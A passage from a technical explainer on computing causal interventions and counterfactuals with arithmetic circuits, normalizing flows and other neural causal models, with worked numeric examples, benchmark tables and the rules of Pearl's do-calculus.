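When every indicator is 1, the terms add up to 1. Setting λ(X=0) and λ(Y=0) to 0 leaves only the terms for treated survivors, which add up to P(X=1, Y=1) = 0.215.

The number of terms doubles with every additional yes-or-no variable, so nobody would store a large polynomial in this form. Moving each factor outside the sums that don't involve it gives

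f = Σ_u θ(u) Σ_z λ(z) θ(z | u) Σ_x λ(x) θ(x | z) Σ_y λ(y) θ(y | x, u)

Each sum becomes an addition node in the circuit and each product a multiplication node. The innermost sum does not depend on z, so the circuit computes it once and uses it for both values of z. Here this gives a modest saving, from 111 arithmetic operations to 41. For a chain of n yes-or-no variables, the polynomial has 2ⁿ terms, but the circuit grows only in proportion to n. *Polynomial Semantics of Tractable Probabilistic Circuits* (2024) proves that any circuit for the network polynomial, whatever its structure, can be used to compute marginal probabilities in time proportional to the circuit's size.

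### One evaluation for do(x)

In his 2022 paper on causal inference, Darwiche computes P(y | do(x)) on the same circuit. He sets every parameter of X to 1, for all values of X and of its parents, then sets the indicators to the event X=x, Y=y and evaluates the circuit once.

Setting the parameters to 1 removes X's factor from every term, and the indicators remove the terms in which X has another value. This leaves the truncated factorisation, summed over the assignments in which Y=y. For do(X=1) in the treatment example, the innermost sum is 1 for resistant people and 0 for everyone else, so the circuit returns 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.25.

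The programmer must also change the indicators for X, because a table of ones is not a probability distribution. If every indicator stayed at 1, the circuit would return a total probability of 2. For a joint intervention, the programmer uses the same method and sets the parameters of all the intervened variables to 1, in any order. Because these parameters are constants, their gradient is zero, as the previous section required.

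### The same answer from a backward pass

Every term of the polynomial contains exactly one parameter of X. With the indicators set to X=x and Y=y, the circuit therefore computes

P(x, y) = Σ_z θ(x | z) × ∂f/∂θ(x | z)

None of these derivatives contains a parameter of X, so setting X's parameters to 1 leaves them unchanged and gives

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z ∂f/∂θ(x | z)

If X has several parents, the sum runs over every combination of their values. *Differential Semantics of Intervention in Bayesian Networks* (Qin, 2015) reported this connection between differentiation and intervention.

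In the treatment example, the derivative is 0.25 × 0.95 × 1 = 0.2375 for Z=1 and 0.25 × 0.05 × 1 = 0.0125 for Z=0. Non-resistant people who take the drug die, so they contribute nothing. The derivatives sum to 0.25, as before. Weighting them by the doctors' treatment rates gives 0.9 × 0.2375 + 0.1 × 0.0125 = 0.215, the observational probability of being treated and surviving.

Once an upward pass has computed every node's value, backpropagation finds all these derivatives in one downward pass, as *Evaluating influence diagrams with decision circuits* (2012) describes. If the programmer sets only the indicators for Y=1 and leaves those for X at 1, one downward pass gives 0.25 for do(X=1) and 0.40 for do(X=0). The same pass also gives the results of interventions on every other variable, including P(Y=1 | do(Z=1)) = 0.265. Intervening on two variables at once would require second derivatives,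 so it is simpler to change the parameters and evaluate the circuit again.

The gate from the previous section also has an exact derivative here, P(y | do(x)) − P(y), because the circuit computes both probabilities.

Fitting the model to data uses the same derivatives. Multiplying ∂f/∂θ(x | z) by θ(x | z) gives P(x, y, z). Darwiche notes that expectation-maximisation, a standard method for fitting models with hidden variables, needs only such probabilities for its updates. Equivalently, the derivative is P(x, y, z) divided by P(x | z). Statisticians call this inverse probability weighting, which weights each treated patient by one over that patient's chance of treatment.

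When that chance is zero, the weighting formula visibly fails because it divides by zero, but the derivative still gives a number. In the earlier case where doctors never give the drug to people without hypertension, every treated patient is resistant, so the records contain no data for estimating θ(Y=1 | X=1, U_r=0). P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) is 0.25 plus 0.75 times that parameter, so the circuit could return anything from 0.25 to 1, depending on the parameter's initial value.

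Hidden variables such as U_r also allow several sets of parameters to fit the data equally well. These sets all give the same value for an identifiable effect, so Darwiche needs only a test of identifiability, not the formula that the do-calculus would produce. One fitted circuit can then be used to compute every identifiable effect. The 2022 paper leaves open how well gradient descent or expectation-maximisation finds good parameters from limited data.

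### How large the circuit gets

Each evaluation and each backward pass takes time proportional to the size of the circuit. Darwiche cites compiled circuits with tens of millions of nodes that run in milliseconds. But the circuit itself may be enormous.

A standard way to build the circuit is variable elimination, which removes one variable at a time by multiplying all the tables that mention it and summing over its values. This leaves a new table over the variable's neighbours. The graph has treewidth w if the largest table covers w + 1 variables under the best elimination order. A chain has treewidth 1. With binary variables and a treewidth of 30, even the best order produces a table with about two billion entries. Finding that order is NP-hard, so compilers use heuristics.

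Deterministic mechanisms offer a way out, even when nobody knows what they are. In an SCM, the parents of a variable, including its noise, fix its value. Its table therefore contains only zeros and ones, with a single 1 for each setting of the parents. Multiplying by such a table twice has the same effect as multiplying by it once, so the compiler may copy it freely. Suppose f(X, Y) is the mechanism that determines X from Y, and the compiler has to compute

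Σ_X f(X, Y) g(X, Z) h(X, W)

Ordinary elimination builds a table over all four variables. With a second copy of f, the expression splits in two:

[Σ_X f(X, Y) g(X, Z)] × [Σ_X f(X, Y) h(X, W)]

For any value of Y, only one value of X contributes to each bracket, and it is the same value in both. If that value is 1, both expressions equal g(1, Z) h(1, W). No table now covers more than three variables, and the compiler needs only the fact that Y determines X, not the function that relates them. Earlier compilers could exploit determinism only when given the parameter values, which causal researchers seldom have.

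Darwiche gives a family of graphs whose circuits are exponentially smaller than their treewidth would suggest. A hidden variable U_X causes X₁ to Xₙ, another hidden variable U_Y causes Y₁ to Yₙ, and each pair Xᵢ and Yⱼ causes a variable Zᵢⱼ, with further arrows among the Z variables. The treewidth is at least n + 1, but the circuit's size grows only as n². Finding the effect of X₁ on Zₙₙ by back-door adjustment would require adjusting for all of X₂ to Xₙ. For n = 30 and binary variables, that sum has more than 500 million terms, while n² is 900.

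The method requires the noise variables to stay in the graph as separate nodes, and the modeller must decide in advance how many values each can take. The compiler cannot copy a table that has already averaged over the noise, such as one with treatment rates of 0.9 and 0.1, because that table is no longer deterministic. Some graphs remain intractable, since exact inference is hard in the worst case.

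### Circuits learned without a causal graph

Researchers also learn circuits directly from data. One example is the sum-product network, a circuit of weighted sums and products whose structure a learning algorithm fits to the joint distribution. It computes observational probabilities as quickly as a compiled circuit does. But its weights belong to mixtures of several variables, so X's mechanism has no parameters of its own that a programmer could set to 1.

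*Interventions and Counterfactuals in Tractable Probabilistic Models* (Papantonis and Belle, 2020) showed that one method of converting a circuit into a Bayesian network cannot recover the mechanisms, although its inventors had suggested using it to study causal relationships. The conversion turns each sum node into a hidden variable with arrows to the observed variables beneath it, and no arrow leaves an observed variable. Cutting the arrows into X and fixing its value therefore leaves the distribution of every other variable unchanged, so P(y | do(x)) always equals P(y). On the treatment data, such a network would give a survival rate of 0.442 both with and without the drug.

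They found probabilistic sentential decision diagrams, which are circuits built around a logical formula, only slightly better. Interventions on the original variables are again trivial, and only those on auxiliary variables, which stand for parts of the formula, have any effect. Both results are specific to the conversions used. A better conversion could add arrows between observed variables, but the joint distribution alone would not determine their direction.

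Suppose instead that the investigator has the causal graph and uses the learned circuit only as a model of the observed distribution. The back-door formula then needs nothing but observational probabilities:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(z) P(x, y, z) / P(x, z)

Any one of these probabilities can be computed quickly from the circuit, but the number of terms in the sum grows exponentially with the number of variables in Z. In *Compositional Probabilistic and Causal Inference using Tractable Circuit Models*, Wang and Kwiatkowska (2023) proved that computing the sum is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula, so an efficient general method is unlikely. They built a small circuit on which the back-door sum amounts to averaging a logistic regression over all its possible inputs, which earlier work had shown to be #P-hard.

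The difficulty comes from dividing by P(x, z), which requires a circuit for its reciprocal, because 1/(a + b) is not 1/a + 1/b. The reciprocal of a sum can be taken term by term if at most one term is non-zero for any given input, a property called determinism. The circuits in the hardness proof are deterministic for complete assignments, but computing P(x, z) requires summing over Y. If two branches of a sum differ only in the value of Y, both then become non-zero, and the sum is no longer deterministic.

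The remedy is to build the circuit so that the values of X and Z alone decide which branch of a sum is active. Wang and Kwiatkowska can then compute the adjustment in polynomial time if all the circuit's products also split the variables according to one fixed tree. *A Compositional Atlas for Algebraic Circuits* (Wang, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2024) shows that the fixed tree is unnecessary if the values of Z alone also decide the active branch in every sum that involves Z. The running time then falls from quadratic to linear in the circuit's size. Both sets of conditions restrict which distributions a circuit of a given size can represent.

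Wang and Kwiatkowska compared their method with simply counting cases, using samples of 1,000 records from known Bayesian networks. With four variables to adjust for, counting was far more accurate, with errors of 0.014 and 0.022 on two networks, compared with 0.269 and 0.180 for the circuit. With 59 and 202 variables, the circuit was more accurate, as counting had errors of 0.051 and 0.098 and the circuit had 0.004 and 0.038. But counting is a weak baseline at that size, because it assigns a probability of zero to any combination missing from the records, and 1,000 records miss nearly all of them. The circuit's running time is more impressive, rising only from 0.5 to 7.9 as the adjustment set grew from 4 variables to 202.

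Interventional sum-product networks avoid the adjustment altogether by learning from the results of interventions, but they give up the guarantee of an exact answer.

### Correcting the concepts in a neural network

Compiled circuits work on named variables with a known graph, but most data for neural networks are images or text. *Causal Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (Chen and Zhao, 2026) connects circuits to such data through a concept bottleneck model, a classifier in which a neural network predicts human-readable concepts from the input and a second component predicts the class from those concepts alone. For example, a doctor who sees that the network has predicted a concept incorrectly can correct it and get a new class prediction.

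When someone corrects a concept, most concept bottleneck models change only that concept. This wastes information when concepts depend on each other. If a doctor corrects "non-smoker" to "smoker", the probability of lung cancer should rise. Chen and Zhao therefore compile a causal graph over the concepts and the class into a circuit, fit its parameters to labelled data, and apply Darwiche's rule to each correction. They assume that the graph is known and has no hidden confounders, and that the concepts contain everything in the input relevant to the class.

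The circuit alone gives the distribution of the other concepts after a correction across the whole population, without regard to the image at hand. The neural network uses the image but does not pass the correction on. An exact combination would require a model of how images depend on the concepts after an intervention, which is rarely available. Chen and Zhao approximate it with a product of experts, a weighted geometric mean of the two distributions:

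Q(a | image) ∝ N(a | image)^(1−α) × C(a)^α

Here a is a full set of concept values, N is the network's distribution with the corrected concept fixed, C is the circuit's interventional distribution, and α sets the balance between them. For example, in MNISTAdd, one of the paper's datasets, each image contains two handwritten digits and the class is their sum. The dataset is built so that the second digit is one more than the first in 80 per cent of cases (with 0 following 9). Suppose an expert says that the first digit is a 3, and the network gives probabilities of 0.6 that the second is a 7 and 0.4 that it is a 4. The circuit gives 0.022 for a 7 and 0.8 for a 4. The combined probability of a 4 is 0.69 at α = 0.3 and 0.96 at α = 0.9.

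Chen and Zhao prove an upper bound on the error of this combination. This bound is smaller than the one for simple overwriting if the circuit's distribution is closer to the truth than the network's. A smaller upper bound does not guarantee a smaller error, so the evidence for the method comes from the experiments, which compared it with five other concept models on five datasets.

| Dataset | Test conditions | Concept accuracy before corrections | Class accuracy with corrections |
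|---|---|---|---|
| Asia and Sachs (samples from known Bayesian networks) | As in training | Not affected by a shift | All models close, the new method slightly ahead |
| MNISTAdd | As in training | Over 92% | New method highest at every number of corrections |
| MNISTAdd | Images upside down | Below 20% | New method ahead of the next best by 23% after one correction |
| cMNISTAdd (coloured digits) | Link between colour and digit reversed | Below 40%, from over 92% | New method highest |
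| CelebA (faces, five attributes) | As in training | Over 85% | All models close, a rival that also uses a causal graph slightly ahead |
| CelebA | Images upside down | About 50% | New method ahead of the next best by 24% after two corrections |

The method was also the most accurate after corrections when an attacker had altered the MNISTAdd and CelebA images to mislead the network, although its accuracy before corrections was relatively low. The gains are thus large only when the network fails. The best α is also higher in that case. It was 0.3 on ordinary images, but on upside-down images accuracy kept rising up to α = 1, where the model ignores the network's predictions for the uncorrected concepts. This works well on MNISTAdd because the data were made in such a way that someone who knows the first digit can guess the second, and hence the sum, correctly 80 per cent of the time without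 looking at the image.

Correcting a concept is also probably not an intervention in Pearl's sense. A doctor who changes "non-smoker" to "smoker" has learned a fact about the patient and has not made anyone smoke. Learning it should change the probabilities of the causes of smoking as well as its effects, so conditioning seems more suitable. The experiments cannot show which operation is better, because Chen and Zhao always corrected causes before their effects. When every cause of a corrected concept has already been corrected, and there are no hidden confounders, the factors for the corrected concepts multiply to their joint probability. Conditioning divides by that probability, which removes the same factors that the do-operator removes. The circuit would have returned the same distributions with either operation, so the gains come from using the dependencies between concepts. Only a test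 that corrected an effect before its cause could show whether the do-operator uses those dependencies better than conditioning does.

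## Interventions in generative networks built from causal mechanisms

A compiled circuit stores each mechanism as a table, and no table can list every possible brain scan. Replacing the tables with neural networks produces a generative model, which turns random noise into artificial cases that resemble the data. The model can include images and continuous measurements as well as yes-or-no variables. The do-operator still applies as long as a programmer can change one mechanism without affecting the others.

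### One network per variable

The simplest design gives each variable its own network, which computes the variable's value from its parents' values and random noise. To generate a sample, the program runs the networks in causal order, computing every parent before its children. For do(X=x), it skips X's network and uses x in place of the output. X's children then receive x, while X's causes keep the values they already had.

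In *Estimating Causal Effects with the Neural Autoregressive Density Estimator* (Garrido, Rich and colleagues, 2020), each network outputs the parameters of a distribution, such as a probability for a yes-or-no variable or a mean and standard deviation for a continuous one. Multiplying the networks' distributions gives the probability of the data, which training maximises. Leaving one network's distribution out of the product gives the truncated factorisation.

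The test used simulated records modelled on a study of kidney stones. In that study, 78 per cent of patients recovered with treatment A and 83 per cent with treatment B, although A did better for both small and large stones. Doctors had mostly given A to patients with large stones, who recover less often. The networks estimated that A raises recovery by 6.32 percentage points, compared with a true value of 5.3. A linear model came almost as close with 6.43, so the test supports the causal design but gives no reason to prefer neural networks.

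This kind of training never compares the model with the result of an intervention. *CausalGAN* (Kocaoglu, Snyder and colleagues, 2017) restates a well-known proposition that gives a reason to trust the model anyway. If two models have the same causal graph, no hidden confounders and the same observational distribution, they give the same distribution under every intervention. The networks therefore don't have to learn the true functions, but the graph has to be correct.

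CausalGAN applies the design to photographs of faces. It is a generative adversarial network, in which a generator learns to make data that a second network cannot distinguish from real data. One generator, wired according to the causal graph, produces labels such as Male and Mustache, and another produces a face from the labels. Conditioning on Mustache=1 gives pictures of men. The intervention do(Mustache=1) also gives pictures of women with moustaches, because being male affects having a moustache and not the reverse. Kocaoglu and colleagues call the quality of these pictures surprising, since the training photographs include no such women. Their theory does not explain the quality, because it assumes that every combination of labels sometimes occurs.

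CausalGAN's generator runs only from noise to data. *Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference* (Pawlowski, Castro and Glocker, 2020) added ways to infer the noise behind an observed case, which counterfactuals require. Its mechanisms can be exactly invertible networks, or networks paired with an encoder, a second network trained to estimate the noise.

Parafita and Vitrià (2021), in *Deep Causal Graphs for Causal Inference, Black-Box Explainability and Fairness*, reduce the design to three operations for each variable: draw a value, compute the probability of a value, and infer the noise behind a value. An intervention replaces the first operation with an assignment. They tried this on artificial salary data in which older workers are mostly men because of a hidden common cause. A salary predictor predicted $4,878 more for men than for women on average. When they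 set everyone's gender and let the other variables respond, the difference was $3,549. The remaining $1,329 came from the link between gender and age, which in these data is not an effect of gender. Their model represents the hidden cause as extra noise that feeds two networks, an approach that neural causal models extend.

### Editing a probabilistic program

In a probabilistic programming language, a model is a program that draws random values, and `do` is a function that takes one program and returns another. PyMC's version takes a model and new values for some of its variables, and returns a separate model with those variables set to the new values. The PyMC tutorial *Interventional distributions and graph mutation with the do-operator* (Vincent, 2023) applies `do` to three programs with the same joint distribution, and `do(x=2)` affects y only in the program where x causes y.

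Pyro, another such language, makes the change while the program runs. When execution reaches the statement that draws X, Pyro supplies the constant instead. It also draws a value of X from the original mechanism but doesn't pass it to anything else. This draw records what X would have been without the intervention, so a programmer can condition on it.

In the treatment example, the model can estimate how the patients whom doctors treat would have fared without the drug. It sets X to 0 but keeps only cases in which the doctor would have chosen X=1. Of these patients, 74.1 per cent are resistant, and 70 per cent of resistant people survive untreated, compared with 30 per cent of the rest. Their survival rate without the drug would therefore have been 0.741 × 0.7 + 0.259 × 0.3 = 0.597. With the drug it is 0.741. The drug raises survival among the patients who get it by 14 percentage points,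 even though giving it to everyone would be worse than giving it to no one.

Pyro's `do` accepts only fixed numbers and arrays. PyMC's also accepts expressions that contain other variables in the model, so an intervention can set a dose based on age. Basis' *Design Notes* for ChiRho, a causal library built on Pyro, describe Pyro's `do` as too limited for most practical problems. ChiRho adds interventions that calculate a variable's new value from the value it would otherwise have had, such as doubling a dose.

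### One network for the whole system

Javaloy and colleagues list two disadvantages of giving every variable its own network. The number of parameters grows with the number of variables, and errors accumulate along causal paths. Suppose training on the earlier three-variable chain gives weights of 2.2 and 3.3 instead of 2 and 3. Each weight is 10 per cent too high, but the estimated effect of x₁ on x₃ is 7.26 instead of 6, or 21 per cent too high. After ten such steps, the estimate would be 159 per cent too high.

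Their alternative is a causal normalizing flow. A normalizing flow is a network that runs in both directions, turning a case x into a list of noise values u and turning u back into x. The noise has a simple known distribution, so the network also gives the probability density of any case:

log p(x) = log p(u) + log |det ∂u/∂x|

The last term corrects for how much the network stretches or compresses the space around x. Training adjusts the parameters to make the observed cases as probable as possible. In an autoregressive flow, each uᵢ depends only on xᵢ and the variables before it in some fixed order, which makes the determinant a simple product. A causal normalizing flow uses the causal order. For the chain, it should learn

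u₁ = x₁

u₂ = x₂ − 2x₁

u₃ = x₃ − 3x₂

*Learning Causal Normalizing Flows from Incomplete Data via Observed-Data Likelihood* (2026) describes a small working version. One network reads x and outputs a shift μᵢ and a log-scale sᵢ for every variable, and the flow computes

uᵢ = μᵢ + exp(sᵢ) xᵢ

Masks remove connections inside the network so that μᵢ and sᵢ depend only on the parents of xᵢ. In the chain, μ₂ should be −2x₁ and s₂ should be 0.

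The theory rests on four assumptions. Each mechanism must be smooth and invertible, so that the values of a variable and its parents determine that variable's noise term. The graph must have no loops. The noise terms must be independent, which rules out hidden confounders. The investigator must know the causal order, though not necessarily every arrow.

Under these assumptions, Javaloy and colleagues apply a theorem by Quanhan Xi and Benjamin Bloem-Reddy: if two such models produce the same observational distribution, their noise variables differ only by an invertible relabelling of each one separately. This is because each variable rises with its own noise, so noise at its 90th percentile produces the 90th percentile of xᵢ among cases with the same earlier values, whatever scale the noise is on. The observational distribution determines those percentiles. Relabelling the noise doesn't change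 the generated x, because the mechanism undoes the relabelling.

The theorem assumes a perfect fit, so the architecture still matters when data is limited. In tests on a four-variable chain, the best design was a single layer from x to u, masked to match the graph, where each uᵢ depends only on xᵢ and its parents. Networks built in the opposite direction, where each xᵢ depends on the noise of all its ancestors, failed on the chain with fewer than three layers. If the investigator supplies only the causal order, the network has to learn which arrows are missing. *Causally Consistent Normalizing Flow* (2025) criticises most causal generative models for approximating the graph in this way instead of enforcing it.

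The single-layer design still accumulates errors because it computes the variables one after another when it generates a case, so an error in x₂ reaches x₃. Its clearer advantage is that it needs only one modest network instead of many.

### Changing the noise instead of the output

A flow usually computes all of x from u at once, as in the compact form x₃ = 6u₁ + 3u₂ + u₃, where overwriting x₂ has no effect on x₃. The remedy, as before, is to change the noise. For do(x₂=5), Javaloy and colleagues' algorithm works like this:

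1. Draw noise, say u = (1, 0.5, −1), and generate x = (1, 2.5, 6.5).
2. Overwrite x₂ to get (1, 5, 6.5).
3. Run the flow from x to u and read off the new u₂, which is 5 − 2 × 1 = 3.
4. Keep the original u₁ and u₃, and generate again from (1, 3, −1). The result is (1, 5, 14).

The final x₃ is correctly 3 × 5 − 1 = 14. The third step also returns a new u₃ of −8.5, the noise that would keep x₃ at its old value of 6.5. A programmer who kept that u₃ would get 6.5 again and conclude that the intervention had no effect on x₃. CAREFL, an earlier causal flow, had a different error. Its fast algorithm computed the new noise with every other variable set to zero, which works only for variables without parents. Here it gives u₂ = 5, which makes x₂ equal to 7 instead of 5.

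Gradients must also pass through the third step. For a general value a, the new noise is u₂ = a − 2u₁, so the derivative of x₃ with respect to u₁ is 6 + 3 × (−2) = 0. If the program applies stop-gradient to the new u₂, backpropagation instead gives 6 for this derivative and 0 for the derivative with respect to a, which should be 3.

The recommended single-layer flow generates variables in order, so a programmer can overwrite x₂ during generation, as in the design with separate networks. The noise method is for flows that don't allow this.

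### Cutting edges in a graph neural network

A graph neural network gives each variable a node and updates the nodes in several rounds, each time using the values of their neighbours. It seems natural to carry out do(X=x) by cutting the edges into X in every round, and a model called VACA does so. Javaloy and colleagues argue that this can give the wrong answer, using the following system:

x₁ = u₁

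x₂ = x₁² u₂

x₃ = 2x₁ + x₂/x₁ + x₂/x₁² + u₃

A network could reproduce the causal model in two rounds. The first computes z₁ = u₁, z₂ = u₁u₂ and z₃ = u₁ + u₂ + u₃. The second computes x₁ = z₁, x₂ = z₁z₂ and x₃ = z₁ + z₂ + z₃. Suppose u₁ = 2 and u₃ = 0, and we apply do(x₂=4). The true x₃ is 2x₁ + x₂/x₁ + x₂/x₁² + u₃ = 4 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 7. Cutting the edges into the second node and holding it at 4 through both rounds gives z₃ = 2 + 4 + 0 = 6 and x₃ = 2 + 4 + 6 = 12.

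The error arises because, after the first round, the node for x₂ holds u₁u₂, an intermediate quantity that the rest of the network depends on, rather than x₂. Choosing u₂ = 4/2² = 1 and leaving the network intact gives the right answer, 7.

This shows that the method can fail, but not that a trained network would arrange its computation this way. Javaloy and colleagues also compared the models on simulated systems, using their corrected do-operator for CAREFL and averaging all figures over five runs. The misfit column gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the model matches the observational distribution exactly.

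| System | Model | Misfit to observed data | Error in average effects | Error in counterfactuals | Training time (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 variables, every pair linked | Causal flow | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| | CAREFL | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| | VACA | 7.71 | 4.78 | 4.19 | 28.82 |
| 9 variables, two chains | Causal flow | 1.51 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.52 |
| | CAREFL | 1.51 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.84 |
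| | VACA | 53.66 | 0.39 | 0.82 | 164.92 |
| 4 variables, Simpson's paradox | Causal flow | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.59 |
| | CAREFL | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.49 |
| | VACA | 13.85 | 0.89 | 1.50 | 49.26 |

VACA did far worse, but it also fitted the observed data badly, so the figures do not show how much of its error came from cutting edges. The comparison with CAREFL is cleaner because both flows fit the data equally well and intervene in the same way, but CAREFL is given only the causal order and often uses several layers. Its larger counterfactual errors suggest that building in the graph helps even when it makes no visible difference to the fit.

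### Counterfactuals in three steps

Simulating an intervention uses fresh noise, whereas computing a counterfactual keeps the noise of a particular case. Pearl's procedure for counterfactuals has three steps: infer the noise from what happened (abduction), replace the mechanism of the variable being changed (action), and recompute the variables it affects (prediction).

Take a patient in the treatment example who went untreated and died, and ask whether the drug would have saved them. The probability of going untreated and dying is 0.4830. Resistant people contribute only 0.0105 to this, because most of them have hypertension and so get the drug, and most of the others survive without it. The first step therefore lowers the probability that this patient is resistant from 0.25 to

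0.0105 / 0.4830 = 0.0217

The second step sets X to 1. In the third step, a treated patient survives if and only if they are resistant, so the probability that the drug would have saved this patient is 0.0217. Skipping the first step would give 0.25, the survival rate if everyone took the drug.

With invertible mechanisms, one pass through the network recovers the noise exactly. Javaloy and colleagues' counterfactual algorithm differs from their interventional one only in starting from an observed case instead of a generated one. For example, if someone observes (1, 2.5, 6.5) in the chain, x₃ would have been 14 had x₂ been 5.

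For images, Pawlowski and colleagues use an encoder to estimate a compact code z for the picture, while a decoder predicts the average pixel values μ from z and the picture's causes. In their experiments the counterfactual image is

new image = old image + μ(z, new causes) − μ(z, old causes)

The decoder's predictions are blurry, but adding only their difference to the original keeps its fine detail.

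One test used handwritten digits altered so that thicker strokes made a digit brighter. Because this process was known, it was possible to compute what each digit should look like with its thickness raised by 2. A model with no arrows into the image had an average pixel error of 41.6. A model in which thickness and brightness affected the image but not each other had an error of 31.8, because it thickened the digits without brightening them. The model with the full causal graph had an error of 17.6. But the second model scored better than the full one on the main measure of fit to the observed data, a lower bound on the log-probability (−5,526 compared with −5,693), so choosing between them by that measure would have selected the model with worse counterfactuals.

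Pawlowski and colleagues also applied the method to brain scans. Raising a person's age in the model enlarged the fluid-filled ventricles and shrank the brain, while the pattern of folds stayed the same. The generated images are plausible, but nobody can observe the true counterfactual. Pawlowski and colleagues suggest comparing the images with a second scan of the same person taken years later.

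Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many small steps, have trouble with abduction, the step of inferring the noise behind an observed case. *The Causal Round Trip* (2025) argues that standard versions lose information in this step, which limits the accuracy of any counterfactual. A simple check is to infer the noise and regenerate the case without changing anything, which should reproduce the original. The paper redesigns the model so that the inference loses no information.

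A model can also pass a counterfactual test by construction. Javaloy and colleagues trained credit classifiers on the noise values that their flow inferred for each applicant, leaving out the noise for sex. These classifiers were about as accurate as classifiers trained on all the original data, and their measured unfairness was exactly zero. But the flow represents a change of sex by altering only the noise that the classifiers never receive, so their decisions could not have changed, whether or not the flow had inferred the right noise.

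### Counterfactuals that no data can settle

Suppose a trial assigns a drug by coin toss and half the patients in each group survive. In one model, the drug has no effect on any patient. In another, it saves half the patients and kills the other half. Both models have the same graph and predict the same result for every experiment. But under the first model, the drug would have saved none of the untreated patients who died, while under the second it would have saved all of them.

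The survival mechanisms in this trial are not invertible. Many noise values are compatible with "untreated and died", and the data do not determine what outcomes those values would produce under treatment. For such cases, *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) computes a range for the counterfactual probability. Here that range is 0 to 1.

The answer of 0.0217 in the treatment example also depended on knowing the mechanisms. With only the graph and unlimited records of X, Y and Z, an investigator could only narrow the probability to a range. Everyone with hypertension survives if treated, so the drug would have saved all the untreated patients with hypertension who died, 0.0071 of the population. Among people without hypertension, 1.64 per cent survive if treated, but the investigator cannot tell from the records whether the same people would also have survived untreated. This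 group could therefore add anything from 0 to 0.0113. Dividing the total by 0.4830 gives a probability between 0.015 and 0.038.

A neural network would still return a single number, determined by its architecture. Pawlowski and colleagues suggest the Gumbel-max trick for discrete counterfactuals. In the coin-toss trial, keeping the same Gumbel noise while changing the treatment never changes the outcome, because the survival probabilities are equal in the two groups. The trick therefore yields the model in which the drug has no effect on any patient. Causal flows yield the same model. Javaloy and colleagues make discrete variables continuous by adding random fractions, and the flow then keeps each patient at the same percentile.

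Models with invertible mechanisms can fit the same data and still give different counterfactuals. Suppose a coin toss sets x₁ to 1 or −1, and u₂ is normal noise with mean zero. The mechanisms x₂ = u₂ and x₂ = x₁u₂ are both invertible for each value of x₁, and they produce the same data. If we observe x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.8, changing x₁ to −1 leaves x₂ at 0.8 in the first model but makes it −0.8 in the second. The theorem behind causal flows excludes the second model because it requires x₂ to increase with u₂ for every value of x₁. For a binary cause such as sex, this requirement is an assumption about people that no amount of data can test.

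### Hidden confounders

Most of these models assume that no hidden variable affects two observed ones. *Debiased Counterfactual Generation via Flow Matching from Observations* (2026) still relies on this assumption, although it uses a more recent way of training flows.

*DeCaFlow* (Almodóvar, Javaloy and colleagues, 2025) extends causal flows to graphs with hidden confounders. One model, trained once on observational data, correctly estimates every effect that the do-calculus can identify. It estimates some other effects using proxies, which are recorded variables that carry information about the hidden confounder. The paper also shows that, for continuous variables, a counterfactual is identifiable whenever the corresponding interventional question is. This cannot hold in general, because the coin-toss trial identifies the drug's average effect but not what the drug would have done for any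 one patient. *Spatial Deconfounder* (2025) mentions the restriction to certain types of variable as a limitation.

DeCaFlow also requires the complete causal graph, including the hidden variables. *CausalProfiler* (2025), a benchmark that generates random causal models, supplied that graph when it tested several methods on linear systems of 10 to 15 variables. Accuracy fell significantly when 60 per cent of the variables were hidden. This was to be expected for ordinary causal flows, which assume that there are no hidden confounders.

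*Flow IV* (2025) instead uses an instrument, a variable that affects the outcome only through the treatment and shares no hidden cause with the outcome. The model allows the noise terms of the treatment and outcome to depend on each other, and a second flow learns their joint distribution.

Without an instrument or a good proxy, one can still calculate how much hidden confounding would change the conclusion. *Sensitivity Analysis to Unobserved Confounding with Copula-based Normalizing Flows* (2025) fixes a correlation ρ between the noise terms of the treatment and the outcome, trains the flow, computes the effect, and repeats this for other values of ρ. For example, suppose the true mechanism is linear, and treatment and outcome are both normal with variance 1 and have a correlation of 0.5. Raising the treatment by one unit then raises the outcome by 0.5 if ρ is 0, by 0 if ρ is 0.5, and by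 1 if ρ is −0.5. All three models fit the data perfectly, so believing in the effect requires some other reason to think that ρ is well below 0.5.

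## Deciding by gradient descent whether an effect can be inferred from data

A causal model trained on observational data always returns a value for an effect, whether or not the data support one. An investigator must therefore check whether the effect is identifiable, meaning that it has the same value in every model that has the given graph and fits the data. Pearl's do-calculus settles this by algebra. Gradient descent can instead be used to search for two models with that graph that fit the data equally well but give different effects.

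### Three rules for removing do(x)

The do-calculus depends on which sets of variables block which paths in the graph. A set blocks a path if the path passes through a variable in the set and the path's two arrows do not meet head to head there. A set also blocks a path if two of the path's arrows meet head to head at a variable and neither that variable nor any of its descendants is in the set.

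The test for each rule is to delete certain arrows and then check that X and W together block every path between Y and Z.

- Rule 1 drops an observation. If the test succeeds after deleting the arrows into X, then P(y | do(x), z, w) equals P(y | do(x), w).
- Rule 2 exchanges an intervention for an observation. If the test succeeds after deleting the arrows into X and the arrows out of Z, then P(y | do(x), do(z), w) equals P(y | do(x), z, w).
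- Rule 3 drops an intervention. If the test succeeds after deleting the arrows into X and the arrows into every member of Z that is not an ancestor of W, then P(y | do(x), do(z), w) equals P(y | do(x), w).

Rule 3 makes an exception for ancestors of W because observing an effect of Z is evidence about the causes of Z, unless someone has set Z.

Pearl's example of tar in smokers' lungs shows the rules at work. Smoking X causes tar M, tar causes cancer Y, and a hidden gene affects both smoking and cancer. Back-door adjustment for the gene is impossible because nobody has recorded it, but the rules still give a formula:

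1. Ordinary probability splits the effect by the amount of tar: P(y | do(x)) = Σ_m P(m | do(x)) P(y | do(x), m).
2. Rule 2 turns P(m | do(x)) into P(m | x). Without the arrows out of smoking, the only path from smoking to tar goes through the gene and cancer, and two arrows meet head to head at cancer.
3. Rule 2, used in reverse, turns P(y | do(x), m) into P(y | do(x), do(m)). Rule 3 then drops do(x), because smoking affects cancer only through tar.
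4. Back-door adjustment for smoking gives the remaining term, P(y | do(m)) = Σ_x′ P(y | m, x′) P(x′).

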